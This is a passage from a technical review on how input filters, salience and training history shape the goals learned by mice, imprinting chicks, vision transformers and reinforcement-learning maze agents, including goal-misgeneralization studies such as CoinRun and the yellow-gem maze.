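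These results complicate the test for a learned goal, because an experimenter might conclude that the same trained mice seek water if they are tested only when thirsty, or food if they are tested only when hungry. Experimenters therefore have to test all the animals in the same state to find out whether a filter changed what they learned.

### Whether gated dopamine steers later learning

Gating could still affect which goals form, because dopamine responses to familiar cues can teach an animal about whatever led to those cues. Suppose a mouse that knows both tones enters a new cage where the left passage leads to the food tone and the right to the water tone. The dopamine response to each tone acts as a prediction error for the passage before it. If learning were proportional to the peaks that Mamaligas and colleagues measured, a hungry mouse's first visits would add about 1.6 times as much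 value to the left passage as to the right, and a thirsty mouse's would add about 1.9 times as much to the right as to the left. The two mice could then keep different preferences even when equally hungry and thirsty. These ratios are illustrative, because the brightness of a glowing protein is not a calibrated measure of learning.

Some evidence supports parts of this argument. In *Mesolimbic Dopamine Encodes Prediction Errors in a State-Dependent Manner*, Papageorgiou, Baudonnat and colleagues let rats eat their fill of either food or sugar solution. The rats then quickly released less dopamine for that reward. *Dissociable contributions of phasic dopamine activity to reward and prediction* showed that stimulating dopamine neurons at the time of a reward can be enough to make animals start seeking the reward and keep seeking it. Replacing a cue with the same stimulation did not have this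 effect.

But a larger dopamine response can also change an animal's behavior immediately, without teaching it anything. When Bacharach and colleagues silenced dopamine neurons each time a mouse with active hunger neurons came near food, the mouse approached the food as often as before but ate much less.

Cone, Fortin and colleagues (2016), in *Physiological state gates acquisition and expression of mesolimbic reward prediction signals*, came closer to testing whether a need affects later learning. They measured dopamine in rats that received salty water, which rats find rewarding only when they lack sodium. The dopamine response to the salt itself depended on the rats' need, even without previous experience. A cue that predicted salt triggered a response only after the rats had extensive experience with salt while they lacked sodium, and the strength of that response then depended on their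 current need.

So a need present during learning can determine whether a cue acquires a dopamine signal. This is compatible with the compartment experiments if rats can remember where salt is without their dopamine neurons responding to that place. But sodium depletion also made salt worth having, so the change in reward, rather than a filter, could explain the result. Bacharach and colleagues tested a new food with the hunger neurons switched on. Dopamine responses to unfamiliar chocolate pellets were modest at first and much larger once the mice had eaten them. But the hunger neurons were active in both sessions, so the comparison cannot show whether hunger at the first meal affected what the mice learned.

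The light-and-sound circuit would allow a cleaner test. Researchers could train new mice with a light and a sound that always indicate the same rewarded side, while suppressing the visual thalamus in half of them. They could then stop the suppression and make the light and sound indicate opposite sides. If the mice trained with weakened vision followed the sound more often than the other mice did, the gate would have influenced which cue they learned to pursue. Nakajima and colleagues used the circuit to study how mice switch between rules they have already learned, so their work doesn't answer this question.

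## Rearing experiments with newborn chicks and simulated counterparts

A chick hatched in darkness has seen nothing, so researchers can choose its visual input from the start and observe what it comes to pursue. A laboratory mouse, by contrast, already has weeks or months of experience by the time it learns to follow a light or a sound.

### How a chick acquires a target

Soon after hatching, chicks form a lasting attachment to an object they have seen, which biologists call filial imprinting. The object is normally the mother hen, but it can be something else. In *Distinct early-life mechanisms of quantity discrimination in domestic chicks*, researchers housed newly hatched chicks for 24 hours with seven red plastic balls hanging in each cage, which makes chicks highly motivated to rejoin the balls.

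To measure the attachment, researchers give a chick a choice between the familiar object and a new one, then calculate the percentage of its approach movements that go towards the familiar object (McCabe, 2026, *Filial Imprinting*). A score of 50 means no preference, and 100 means the chick approached only the familiar object. McCabe reports that fifteen minutes with a rotating red box, lit from inside, can produce a preference that lasts at least two days.

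Imprinting meets the behavioural definition of a learned goal, but it depends more on input than the maze agent's goal did. The maze agent learned to seek yellow things because reaching them earned points. The chick gets neither food nor warmth from the red balls. It has an innate drive to stay close to a companion, and its early input determines what it treats as a companion. This resembles Byrnes's division between a steering system and a learning system.

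Chicks' learning about an object can depend on when they rest, as well as on seeing it. McCabe describes an experiment in which all the chicks had two one-hour sessions with the same object. Those that could rest undisturbed from about five to eleven hours after training began ended with an average score of 85, while those that could rest only after that period averaged 56.

Researchers have also given chicks an imprinting target without using their eyes. They sent 1.5 or 4.5 electrical pulses per second into the part of the forebrain that stores memories of the imprinted object. The chicks later approached a light that flashed at the same rate as the pulses they had received. Pulses to two visual areas had no such effect. The signals that reach the memory region may therefore matter more than what the eyes take in. If so, a filter anywhere between the eyes and that region could change what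 a chick imprints on.

### A stuffed fowl against a red box

Zanon, Lemaire and Vallortigara (2021), in *Steps towards a computational ethology*, cite evidence that chicks instinctively prefer face-like patterns and objects that move like living animals. According to McCabe, the preference for faces is not specific to hens, and chicks will also approach a stuffed duck or even a stuffed polecat, which is a predator. In the leading theory, these preferences bring the chick close to an animal, and the chick then learns through imprinting what that particular animal looks like. An innate attentional filter thus selects what the chick learns about.

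Cherepov, Tiunova and Anokhin (2022), in *The power of innate*, tested how far an artificial object can overcome this bias. They trained 125 chicks, each in a running wheel facing either a rotating stuffed jungle fowl or a rotating, lit red box. Training lasted one 40-minute session or three. The chicks ran more towards the fowl than towards the box. Ten minutes after training, however, the chicks trained with the box preferred their own object more strongly than those trained with the fowl did. By the next day, this difference had disappeared.

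The researchers then showed some of the chicks the other object for 40 minutes. A day later, chicks that had started with the fowl still directed 67% of their running towards it, while chicks that had started with the box directed 48% towards the box, effectively no preference. The evidence for this difference is modest, because the test of whether the starting object changed the pattern of scores gave p = 0.09.

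Cherepov and colleagues think that the innate preference for the fowl keeps developing after hatching and weakens the attachment to the box. The phase in which young chicks explore new things is a less likely explanation, because it should also have shifted the preferences of chicks trained on the fowl, which stayed the same. These preferences would have been hard to forecast, because the object that attracted more running in training did not produce the stronger preference ten minutes later, and the preference at ten minutes did not last.

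### Raising chicks with one object

In automated controlled rearing, researchers know every object a chick has seen. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. Chicks hatch in darkness and live alone in white chambers with a screen at each end. The only objects they see are on the screens. The researchers feed them grain because a heap of grain has no fixed shape. Cameras record the chicks around the clock. During the first week, a single virtual object appears on one screen at a time. In the second week, the chick can choose between that object and an unfamiliar one.

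In one experiment, the object swung back and forth through only 60 degrees during the first week. In most tests, the researchers then showed it from new angles and showed the unfamiliar object from the old angle. Pixel by pixel, the unfamiliar object was usually closer to what the chick had seen, so a chick that wanted the familiar picture should have gone to the unfamiliar object. Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023) report in *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* that 87% of the chicks recognised their own object across the new views. The chicks' goal was therefore closer to the object than to its picture.

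Researchers can also change the input while keeping the object the same. Wood and Wood (2024), in *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, compared 11 chicks raised with a shaded, coloured object and 12 raised with a moving line drawing of it. They tested each group on the kind of image it had grown up with. All 11 chicks in the surface group recognised their object. The line-drawing group performed at chance overall, despite more than 100 hours with the drawing, and only four of the 12 chicks did better than chance. Two more experiments, one with an object that rotated 360 degrees and one with flat shapes, gave the same overall result.

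The four successes suggest that the drawings contained enough information to identify the object. Removing surfaces made the object hard for chicks to learn, but not impossible, so Wood and Wood overstate the result when they conclude that object recognition requires experience with surfaces. Their surface groups also came from their earlier published experiments, which makes the comparison less reliable than if they had raised both groups together.

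### From colour to shape

Researchers can also train artificial networks in simulated copies of these chambers. In *Computational origins of shape perception*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025) used this method to find out which visual experiences make a network sensitive to shape. They trained four vision transformers, which split an image into patches and use attention layers to combine them. The models had 5.8, 16.9, 36.4 and 59.4 million adjustable weights.

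The training used no labels or rewards. It adjusted each model to produce similar codes for images that occurred within about 300 milliseconds of each other, and different codes for images further apart in time. The researchers then tested each model on pictures of 16 objects, one for each combination of four shapes and four colours. A model's shape score was the average similarity between its codes for objects of the same shape, and its colour score was the same average for objects of the same colour.

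Before training, all four models grouped the objects by colour. The researchers then trained some of them on video from head-mounted cameras worn by people, and others on 80,000 images recorded by a camera moving through a virtual chick chamber. The chamber contained one rotating object with two faces that differed in colour and shape. Each colour therefore always appeared with the same shape, as in the example of red crosses and blue rings.

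In the full version, the camera travelled between random places and turned in every direction at each one. The researchers also restricted the views in several ways. The table gives the shape score and then the colour score, averaged over three training runs.

| Training | 5.8 million | 16.9 million | 36.4 million | 59.4 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 / 0.91 | 0.07 / 0.90 | 0.07 / 0.90 | 0.07 / 0.91 |
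| Video from people | 0.14 / 0.81 | 0.65 / 0.23 | 0.71 / 0.21 | 0.63 / 0.30 |
| Chamber, all views | 0.26 / 0.66 | 0.62 / 0.12 | 0.84 / 0.06 | 0.82 / 0.03 |
| Chamber, no head movements | 0.32 / 0.39 | 0.55 / 0.18 | 0.27 / 0.23 | 0.19 / 0.21 |
| Chamber, jumps between places | 0.26 / 0.56 | 0.44 / 0.22 | 0.27 / 0.23 | 0.18 / 0.23 |
| Chamber, jumps nearer and farther only | 0.25 / 0.54 | 0.46 / 0.23 | 0.23 / 0.19 | 0.20 / 0.25 |
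| Chamber, jumps left and right only | 0.41 / 0.44 | 0.86 / 0.06 | 0.24 / 0.23 | 0.20 / 0.22 |
| Chamber, images in random order | 0.09 / 0.93 | 0.18 / 0.85 | 0.36 / 0.48 | 0.21 / 0.60 |

With all views available, the three larger models learned to group objects by shape. In the two largest, restricting the views removed the preference for shape but did not restore the preference for colour. The model with 16.9 million weights was an exception, especially when the camera jumped only left and right. The researchers trained ten more copies of it under that restriction, and four grouped objects by shape, compared with nine out of ten trained with all views. Chance differences between training runs can therefore determine which feature a model relies on.

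The network's design also matters. The researchers repeated the chamber experiments with a convolutional network, which has built-in assumptions about how nearby pixels relate. It scored at least 0.94 for shape under every restriction on the camera's movement, but only 0.14 when the images came in random order. A designer who knew only the camera's movements could not have predicted which feature a network would favour.

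### Changing colours and simulated retinas

Whether the models learned shape also depended on how the researchers altered the images during training, as well as on varied views. They had blurred, cropped or flipped images at random, turned some grey and shifted the colours of others. Without these changes, every model trained on the video from people still relied on colour, scoring at most 0.05 for shape. Blurring, cropping and flipping made no difference, but turning some images grey raised the shape scores to between 0.62 and 0.79, and shifting the colours raised them to between 0.78 and 0.85. Shifting colours worked even for the smallest model, which had failed to learn shape from the same video when the researchers combined all the changes.

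This probably happened because the training rewards codes that match across neighbouring images. If an object's colour changes at random from one image to the next, colour no longer helps with the matching, but shape still does. In the chamber, the object's colour and shape always appeared together, and the random colour changes broke that link before the images reached the model.

Animals' eyes may have an effect similar to that of software that shifts colours. In the human eye, the cells that detect colour are concentrated near the centre, and most of the rest detect only brightness. Pandey and colleagues imitated this with a filter that kept colour in a small circle at the centre of each image and turned everything else grey. They removed all the other image changes and trained the models on the video from people.

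With a circle of radius 7.5 pixels in an image of 320 by 320 pixels, the three larger models scored between 0.61 and 0.71 for shape and between 0.24 and 0.35 for colour. When the radius was 30 pixels, the circle still covered less than 3% of the image, but the models scored at most 0.02 for shape and at least 0.97 for colour. An agent might therefore still rely on colour even if its designer removed 97% of the colour from its input.

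The researchers also built a more realistic retina, which blurred the edges of the image, magnified the centre and moved the colour region towards whatever was moving. They tested it with the 16.9-million-weight model. Shape scored higher than colour on two sets of test objects, 0.47 to 0.23 and 0.60 to 0.18, but the scores tied at 0.44 on another. With this retina, the model favoured shape even when the colour region had a radius of 30, so the size of that region is not the only factor. Because the researchers changed several properties at once, it is unclear which of them made the difference.

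The comparison of circle sizes changed only the filter and kept the network designs, training rule and video the same, so it is strong evidence that a filter can determine which feature dominates a network's internal code. But the models only sorted pictures; they received no reward, took no actions and pursued no goals. The simple credit rule suggests that if an agent learned values from a code dominated by shape, shape would gain most of the value, but testing this would need a separate experiment.

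### Simulated agents that imprint

The same laboratory has also built agents that act. In *Development of collective behavior in newborn artificial agents*, Lee, Wood and Wood (2021) gave simulated birds a form of curiosity. Each bird had a network that predicted what the bird would see next, and the bird earned a reward when the prediction was wrong. In a plain white room, the least predictable thing was a moving object, so the birds learned to approach it.

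The researchers then switched off learning and gave each bird a choice between its object and one that differed in colour or in shape. The birds spent more time with the familiar object in both tests. Learning had to be off because a bird that kept learning would have moved on to less predictable things. Real chicks are similarly limited by the sensitive period for imprinting, which closes after the first days of life. The researchers did not make the birds choose between the right colour and the right shape, so the experiment can't show which they valued more.

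In another experiment, ten birds grew up together in a virtual field and ten grew up without companions. When the researchers later put the birds in groups, those raised together stayed close to one another. Their average distance to the nearest neighbour was 0.40 times what random placement would give. For birds raised alone, it was 1.19 times. Early input affected what the birds pursued, but it also changed their rewards, which depended on how well they predicted what they saw. The experiment therefore does not test whether input matters when reward stays fixed.

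Agents driven by curiosity also imprint much less reliably than chicks. Pak and colleagues raised 312 agents in copies of the chick chambers, using three versions of curiosity. Every chick imprinted, but only 37% of the agents did. Only 5% of the agents recognised their object from new angles, while 21% preferred the unfamiliar object, which looked more like the picture they had grown up with. Agents with the same design and surroundings often developed different preferences, so an individual agent's goal is hard to predict.

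Garimella, Pak and colleagues (2024), in *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation*, replaced curiosity with a direct reward. At each step, an agent earned a reward equal to the fraction of its view that the object filled. All the agents with the simplest network learned to approach the object. During training, the object always appeared on the same background. The researchers then showed familiar and new objects on familiar and new backgrounds.

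Chicks raised with one object on one background preferred that object on every combination of backgrounds. The background strongly influenced the simple agents' choices, and they chose at chance when both objects had the familiar background or both had a new one. None of the other networks the researchers tried solved the task either. This resembles goal misgeneralization, but choices at chance don't show that the agents were competently pursuing another goal.

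In a 2026 talk abstract, Samantha Wood, who worked on all of these simulations, says that perceptual and cognitive abilities can emerge from combining flexible networks with structured bodies. An innate preference for motion may be part of what the agents lacked. The object rotated in front of a still picture, so a chick drawn to movement would have had a reason to separate the two. The agents, by contrast, earned the same reward in training whether they recognised the object alone or together with its background.

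## Maze agents: how inputs affect which goal is learned

Langosco and colleagues were the first to demonstrate goal misgeneralization experimentally. They used simple video games in which a program generates new levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorizing one route.

### Moving the coin

The CoinRun agent that ignored the moved coin was trained on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end. It had to avoid enemies and obstacles, and its only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin.

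An agent that only runs right still collects many coins by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper that shares the game's name, reports that a similar agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent, so most of those coins are not evidence that the agent was seeking them. In one level, the trained agent jumped against the right-hand wall forever while the coin lay in view behind it. Langosco and colleagues also found that their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy that couldn't see the coin, so it may not have ignored coins entirely.

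They then trained more agents, placing the coin at random in some of the training levels. With just 2% of levels changed this way, agents ran past the coin much less often, and changing more levels reduced this further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Shah and colleagues, repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of each level. Those agents later collected coins anywhere in a level.

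In mazes, it was harder to stop agents from relying on position. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and it kept going to the corner when they moved the cheese. When they varied the cheese's position around the corner during training, agents still relied on location until the area it could appear in was quite large. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built a similar maze and varied how often the cheese was outside the corner. With standard training, agents favoured the corner until the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of levels. In another maze, the cheese was normally on a dish, and separating the two in 1% of levels was enough to stop agents from favouring the dish.

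A few informative levels may not be enough to teach an agent to seek the cheese. Suppose the return from each level lies between 0 and 1. An agent that always goes to the corner loses nothing when the cheese is there, and at most 1 when it is not. If a fraction α of the levels have the cheese elsewhere, the agent's average loss is at most α. Training that stops within ε of the best possible return can therefore produce a corner-seeker whenever α ≤ ε. Like the lemma of Friedl and colleagues, this argument shows only what training may produce, but unlike the lemma, it also covers proxies that match the intended goal only most of the time. The tenfold difference between the corner and the dish suggests that salience matters too.

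Abdel Sadek and colleagues reduced the problem by using a second program to search for levels where the agent fell furthest short of the best possible return, then training the agent more on those levels. In the corner maze, this worked when only 1% of the original levels had the cheese outside the corner.

Moving coins and cheese changes which features occur together in training but doesn't change the input filter, so these results don't measure a filter's effect. However, they show that a filter could have more influence on which goal is learned when training rarely separates the proxy from the intended goal.

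### Losing skill and pursuing another goal

Langosco and colleagues' formal definition compares an agent with a goal and an unoptimized policy as explanations of a path. They tested it on paths constructed by rule in a 20-by-20 grid. The calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent had produced the paths that led efficiently to the goal's old location. The probability was 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they happened to meet a route that had worked in training. Both kinds of path can miss the moved goal, but only the efficient ones count as goal misgeneralization.

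In CoinRun, the researchers also looked inside the agent's network, which has an actor that selects actions and a critic that estimates value. The critic gave its highest estimates at the end of the level, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. To test whether the actor was heading for the end wall or just heading right, they let the agent pass through the wall. It went through and kept going all 114 times, even though the critic's estimate had peaked just before the wall.

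The actor and critic receive the same images, share most of their visual layers, and are trained on the same rewards, but they learned different proxies. Knowing the agent's observations and rewards would therefore not have been enough to predict both proxies.

In another game, the agent sometimes treated part of the display as a target. It earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In the test levels, the agent went out of its way to collect every key, although it needed only half of them. Collected keys appeared in the top right corner of the screen, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of a run trying to reach them instead of opening the remaining chests.

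### Changing only the observations

Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, set out a general way to change only what an agent observes. They write the observation in level θ as

φ_θ(s) = h(f(s), g_θ(s)),

where *s* is the state. The function f produces the part of the observation that depends on the state in the same way in every level, such as the player's character. The function g_θ produces the part that varies between levels, such as the background, and h combines the two. The available actions, their consequences and the rewards are the same in every level.

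Suppose the state is a number *s*, which the agent should output. The agent observes two numbers, o₁ and o₂, and outputs w₁o₁ + w₂o₂. The first number always equals *s*. The second equals *s* in some levels and −*s* in others. If the agent trains only on levels where both numbers equal *s*, any weights that add up to 1 give perfect results. Weights that start at zero and change by small corrections will grow equally and stop at 0.5 each. In a level where the second number is −*s*, the two terms then cancel and the agent outputs 0 instead of *s*. Training on both types of level equally often would bring w₂ down to 0 and w₁ up to 1.

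Song and colleagues proved that the usual training method can't remove this kind of reliance in a simple one-level, linear version of the problem. In longer linear tasks, they found that enlarging the level-specific part of the observation made agents do worse in new levels. Adding layers to the network helped, even though extra linear layers don't let it compute anything new. The same filter can therefore have different effects on networks of different depths.

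The researchers found a real case in the game Sonic the Hedgehog, where agents earned rewards for moving right. They mapped which parts of the picture most affected the agent's decisions, and these included the scoreboard and timer, as well as clouds and other background details. An agent that saw only the scoreboard reached the same training reward as one that saw the whole screen. This was possible because the game runs the same way each time, so an agent can use the timer alone to decide when to jump.

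The researchers then covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training. Removing this information improved the agents' performance on new levels. The average reward rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one type of network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another. The standard deviation between training runs was 40.

But this doesn't show that the rectangle changed the agents' goals. An agent can use a timer to decide when to jump without pursuing the timer. Song and colleagues measured reward, but an agent in a new level could earn less because it jumped at the wrong moment or because it was pursuing something else. To tell which, they would have needed to give the agent a choice between targets.

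In *Beyond Information Sufficiency*, Bhat, Suleymanova and Bellinger (2026) also found a large effect on competence. They trained an agent to reach for targets with a six-joint robot arm by setting the velocity of the arm's hand. One version of the agent received nine numbers based on the arm's joints, and another received nine based on positions in space. The two sets are equivalent in theory, because trigonometry converts one into the other, yet the success rates differed by more than 60 percentage points. The version with spatial positions learned faster and also worked on a physical arm without further training.

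One likely reason is that an agent given the positions of the hand and target only has to move the hand along the difference between them, while an agent given the joint angles also has to learn the trigonometry. So inputs with the same information can differ greatly in how easily an agent learns from them, which supports the idea of salience. However, an arm missing its target isn't evidence that the agent learned a different goal.

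### Why the agent chose the yellow gem

The yellow-line maze does offer a choice between targets. Langosco and colleagues' agent chose the yellow gem over the red line in 89% of 102 test runs, excluding runs where the red line blocked the way to the gem. The agent seems to have learned about colour and ignored shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek found several reasons to doubt this. Besides often erasing the line, shrinking the images reduced either object to only one to four coloured pixels, leaving very little shape to recognize. The red line also contained a few yellow pixels, and the gem was a slightly different yellow from the line in training.

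They therefore built a simpler version with mazes of 5 by 5 squares, pure colours and no dead ends, so that neither object could block the way to the other. An agent took about 40 minutes to train instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents and test them in over 10 million runs. Agents within each group differed only in their random seed.

The first 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line in mazes with textured backgrounds. Most later preferred a yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. With a blue line, some agents became much worse at reaching either object.

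To a person, a red line and a green line look equally unlike a yellow one, but in the colour channels the agent receives, each shares a different part of the yellow line's signal.

| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training target) | 255 | 255 | 0 |
| Yellow gem | 255 | 255 | 0 |
| Red line | 255 | 0 | 0 |
| Green line | 0 | 255 | 0 |
| Blue line | 0 | 0 | 255 |

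During training, an agent can find the yellow line using the red channel, the green channel or both. Suppose it relies on green and the background is black. If it has to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it can't see the line, so it goes to the gem. If the line is green instead, the line and the gem look equally bright to it, so it can choose by shape, and it goes to the line. The same agent seems to care about colour in the first test and shape in the second, although it has learned nothing in between. An agent that relies on the red channel should make the opposite choices.

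This account doesn't explain why the first 100 agents treated red and green lines so differently. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected the background textures, whose colours are not evenly spread across the channels. They trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds, and the results for red and green lines were much more alike. When these agents had to choose between a red line and a green line, roughly equal numbers preferred each. Many had no strong preference, which suggests they had learned to use both channels.

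Changing the background comes close to testing whether a filter influences which goal an agent learns. But Ramanauskas and Şimşek changed the backgrounds in both training and testing, so the textures may have influenced which channel the agents learned to use, or may only have made some test objects harder to see. Training agents on textured backgrounds and testing them on black ones, and the reverse, would help separate these explanations.

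A grey background makes every line visible in all three channels. As expected, it removed the difference between red and green lines, but it also made many agents less competent in the tests. Changing a filter to influence an agent's goal may therefore also make the agent less competent.

### What the encoding predicts

If agents choose objects by colour channel, one choice should help predict another. An agent that prefers a green line to a red line probably relies on the green channel, so it should also prefer a yellow gem to a red line. Across the 100 agents trained on black backgrounds, Ramanauskas and Şimşek found a correlation of about 0.75 between the two preferences (R² = 0.56).

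This is good evidence that the encoding matters, but the red line appears in both tests, so an agent that avoided red lines for another reason would also fit the pattern. The researchers also measured both preferences after training, so their regression can predict one choice from another, but it can't predict from the training set-up which channel an agent will use.

Some agents did not fit this pattern. One preferred a green line to a red line, as an agent relying on green would, but also preferred the red line to the yellow gem. It may have learned about both shape and colour. Agents that preferred the red line tended to lose some skill, while those that preferred the green line did not, perhaps because of the colours of the maze walls or of the mouse that represents the agent.

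Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 agents to find a red line on a black background, where the target appears only in the red channel. They then offered the agents a yellow line and a red gem. They expected the agents to choose the line, because the two objects are equally bright in the red channel and differ there only in shape. Roughly half pursued the gem instead, and the researchers could not explain why. One possibility is that the yellow line's green signal, which the training target lacked, led some agents to avoid it. Agents from this group also seemed to avoid green and blue lines in other tests, and the researchers suggest the agents may have mistaken those lines for walls.

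The channel account therefore explains much of what the agents did, but it fails in a case that should have been easy to explain. The evidence for it also comes from changing the objects and backgrounds, because the researchers always used the same three colour channels. A more direct test would keep the mazes and rewards the same but encode the pictures differently, for example with one number for hue and another for brightness. Yellow would then have its own hue value, between those of red and green.

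### What the random seed leaves open

A yellow line on a black background is equally bright in the red and green channels, so the line itself doesn't favor either channel. The random seed seems to determine which one an agent prefers, though the experiments don't show whether it does so through the starting weights or the training mazes.

*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a 2022 forum post, proposes that agents tend to learn the simplest goal that succeeds in training, because more settings of a network's weights produce it. This could explain CoinRun, where "go to the end" is simpler than "pick up the coin and go to the end". The post includes no experiments, and its proposal doesn't explain the yellow line result, since detecting red is no simpler than detecting green. A reply to the post suggests that the order in which a network learns things may matter more, in which case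 a chance event early in training could determine which goal it learns.

To look for rare results, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to find a white line on a black background. White is visible in all three colour channels, which gives agents more ways to succeed. They then tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 runs per pair. Two agents did not prefer the white line to a yellow one and seemed to ignore the blue channel. Another had no preference between colours and remained highly competent in every test. One agent did worse than random movement whenever each of the two lines appeared in only one channel. Only one of the 512 strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while staying highly competent.

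With so many agents and tests, some odd results are bound to appear, and the researchers dismissed one of their findings as a probable statistical accident. But an agent's strong preference over 1,000 runs is unlikely to be an accident. It is less certain how often such agents occur. If the true rate is 1 in 512, most experiments on learned goals would miss them, because a team that trains 10 agents has about a 2% chance of producing one, and a team that trains 100 has about an 18% chance.

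Variation between seeds can also hide the effect of a change in training. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained models for two reward objectives, with three seeds each, and measured how much the models' behaviour depended on their stated reasoning. For one objective, the result ranged from −0.070 to +0.110 across seeds, while the averages for the two objectives differed by only about 0.06. Comparisons of input filters carry the same risk, although this experiment did not study goals.

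Factors other than the seed also affect whether agents prefer colour or shape. Brown and Young, whose agents relied more on shape, gave each maze square 16 by 16 pixels, enough to draw a recognizable cross or ring. The original yellow-line agent had at most a few pixels per square. Resolution might have favoured colour in one experiment and shape in the other. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because Ramanauskas and Şimşek's simplified mazes had squares about 13 pixels wide, and most of the first 100 agents still chose the yellow gem over the red line. Brown and Young also used different colours (red, green and blue), each of which occupies one channel, so none of their coloured targets offered the choice of channels that yellow does. They trained each agent with a single seed, so their results don't show how often a second run would have reversed a particular preference.

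## Predicting an agent's preferences from its training history

Ramanauskas and Şimşek could predict one of an agent's choices from another, but only after the agent had finished training. Brown and Young tried to predict an agent's preferences from its training alone, which is harder. They trained maze agents in many systematically different ways and looked for a rule that connects the goals that earned reward, and the order in which they came, to the objects the agents later pursued.

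### Training histories and tests

Each maze was an 8-by-8 grid containing black walls and a goal object. The goal was black, red or blue and had the shape of a cross, diamond, plus sign or ring, which gives 12 possible goals. The agent gained 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 for each step that didn't reach it, and a run lasted at most 200 steps. The goal kept the same colour and shape throughout a training stage, so, as with the yellow line, the agent could have learned to pursue either the colour or the shape.

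The researchers trained twelve agents on one goal each. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy on one of the eight red or black goals. This produced 96 agents with two training stages. They skipped blue as a second colour because red and blue each occupy one colour channel and should give mirror-image results. They trained another 190 agents with a distractor, an object that had no effect on the reward, for a total of 298 agents.

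Each test maze contained two objects. The researchers added a new colour, green, and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond, to the features used in training. This gave 24 objects and 276 pairs. Each agent was run 100 times on each pair, for a total of about 8 million runs, including some in which the agent reached neither object.

The agents' preferences were coherent, with fitted scores predicting the more popular object in 89.73% of held-out pairs, excluding near-ties.

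### What the agents came to value

To measure how much an agent valued a feature, Brown and Young averaged its scores for all the objects with that feature. After a single training stage, shape usually influenced an agent's preferences more than colour did. The agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red things, but the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and cared only a little about diamonds. Black had the weakest influence of all the training features, probably because the walls were also black.

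Agents kept values they had learned early in training. An agent that trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, although the second stage rewarded neither feature. Agents whose goals had included a wider variety of features also pursued more kinds of object.

Existing values also inhibited new ones. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued crosses much less than one trained only on the red cross. Its preference for red grew instead. As a result, reversing the order of two goals that shared a feature could change the agent's final preferences considerably. The researchers saw no strong order effects when the goals had nothing in common.

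Brown and Young found that agents learned much less about a new feature of a goal when the goal's other feature was already familiar. Networks can lose some of their ability to learn as training continues, and Brown and Young consider their results consistent with this. But a general loss can't be the whole explanation, because it should weaken learning about any second goal, whether or not one of its features is familiar.

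### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young's forecasting method, latent policy gradients, replaces an agent's 4.8 million network weights with ten numbers and simulates how training changes them. It describes each object by a list φ of ten ones and zeros, one for each colour and shape. For a red cross, the entries for red and cross are 1 and the rest are 0. The object's value to the agent is

v(φ) = φ · S**w**,

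where **w** holds the ten changing numbers. S, the saliency matrix, is a fixed table that all the simulated agents share. Its diagonal entries mainly determine how readily each feature gains value. The other entries let training on one feature raise or lower the value of another, which the researchers call feature confusion.

The method uses the objects' values to calculate the probability of each choice. If the maze contains objects a and b, the chance of reaching a first is exp(vₐ) / (exp(vₐ) + exp(v_b) + 1), where the 1 represents reaching neither. If it contains only the goal, the chance of reaching it is p = σ(v), where σ is the logistic function.

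Simulated training changes **w** in small steps to increase p + τh(p). The term h(p) is the entropy of the outcome, which is largest when p is one half, so it keeps the agent from becoming completely certain to reach the goal. The number τ sets how much this term counts. The direction and size of each step come from the gradient

(1 − τv) p(1 − p) Sᵀφ.

The first factor reaches zero when v = 1/τ, so training stops once the goal has that value. Until then, every step points in the same direction, Sᵀφ. All the settings of **w** that give the goal a value of 1/τ form a hyperplane, the equivalent of a flat surface in a space with more dimensions. Because Sᵀφ is perpendicular to this hyperplane, training moves **w** straight to the nearest point on it, a step known as projection:

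**w**_new = **w** + [(1/τ − φ · S**w**) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ.

The fraction is the goal's remaining shortfall in value divided by the squared length of Sᵀφ. A second training stage starts from the first stage's final **w** and projects it onto the second goal's hyperplane.

### A worked example

Suppose S is diagonal, with entries of 2 for every shape and 1 for every colour. The weights start at zero and the target value 1/τ is 5. For a red cross, Sᵀφ has entries of 2 for cross and 1 for red, so its squared length is 4 + 1 = 5. The shortfall is also 5, so the fraction is 1 and the weights become 2 for cross and 1 for red. Multiplying by S again gives values of 4 for cross and 1 for red.

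Now the agent trains on a blue cross. It already values the cross at 4, so the shortfall is 1 and the fraction is 1/5. The weight for cross rises by 0.4, which adds 0.8 to its value, and blue gains 0.2. If the agent had started with the blue cross, blue would have reached 1.

| Training | Value of cross | Value of red | Value of blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Red cross, then blue cross | 4.8 | 1 | 0.2 |
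| Blue cross | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue cross, then red cross | 4.8 | 0.2 | 1 |

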